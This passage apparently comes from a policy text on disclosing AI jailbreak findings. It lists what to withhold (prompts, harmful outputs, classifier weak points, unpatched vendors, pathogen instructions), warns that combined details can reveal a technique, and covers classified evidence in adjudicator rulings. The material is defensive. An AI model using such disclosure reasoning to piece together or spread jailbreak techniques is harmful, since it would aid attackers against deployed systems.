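The prompt, the model's harmful answers, and anything that shows where a classifier is weak should not be published. Neither should the names of organisations whose software still has the flaws. Some of this can be published after a repair, but instructions for a pathogen never should be.

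Items that are harmless individually may together reveal the technique. A reader who learns the type of request, the model's version and the date of the repair has far fewer possibilities to search. The adjudicator could check for this by giving the draft to a few skilled testers who don't know the technique, and telling another group only that a jailbreak exists. If the first group finds the technique much faster, the draft contains too much detail.

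Secret intelligence needs more care, because the outcome of a ruling can reveal it. If the published tests show almost no uplift and the adjudicator still keeps the model offline, readers, including the attackers, will guess that an agency knows about a planned attack. The adjudicator can acknowledge relying on classified evidence without describing it, and should also state whether the restriction would have stood without that evidence, unless the answer would expose the source.
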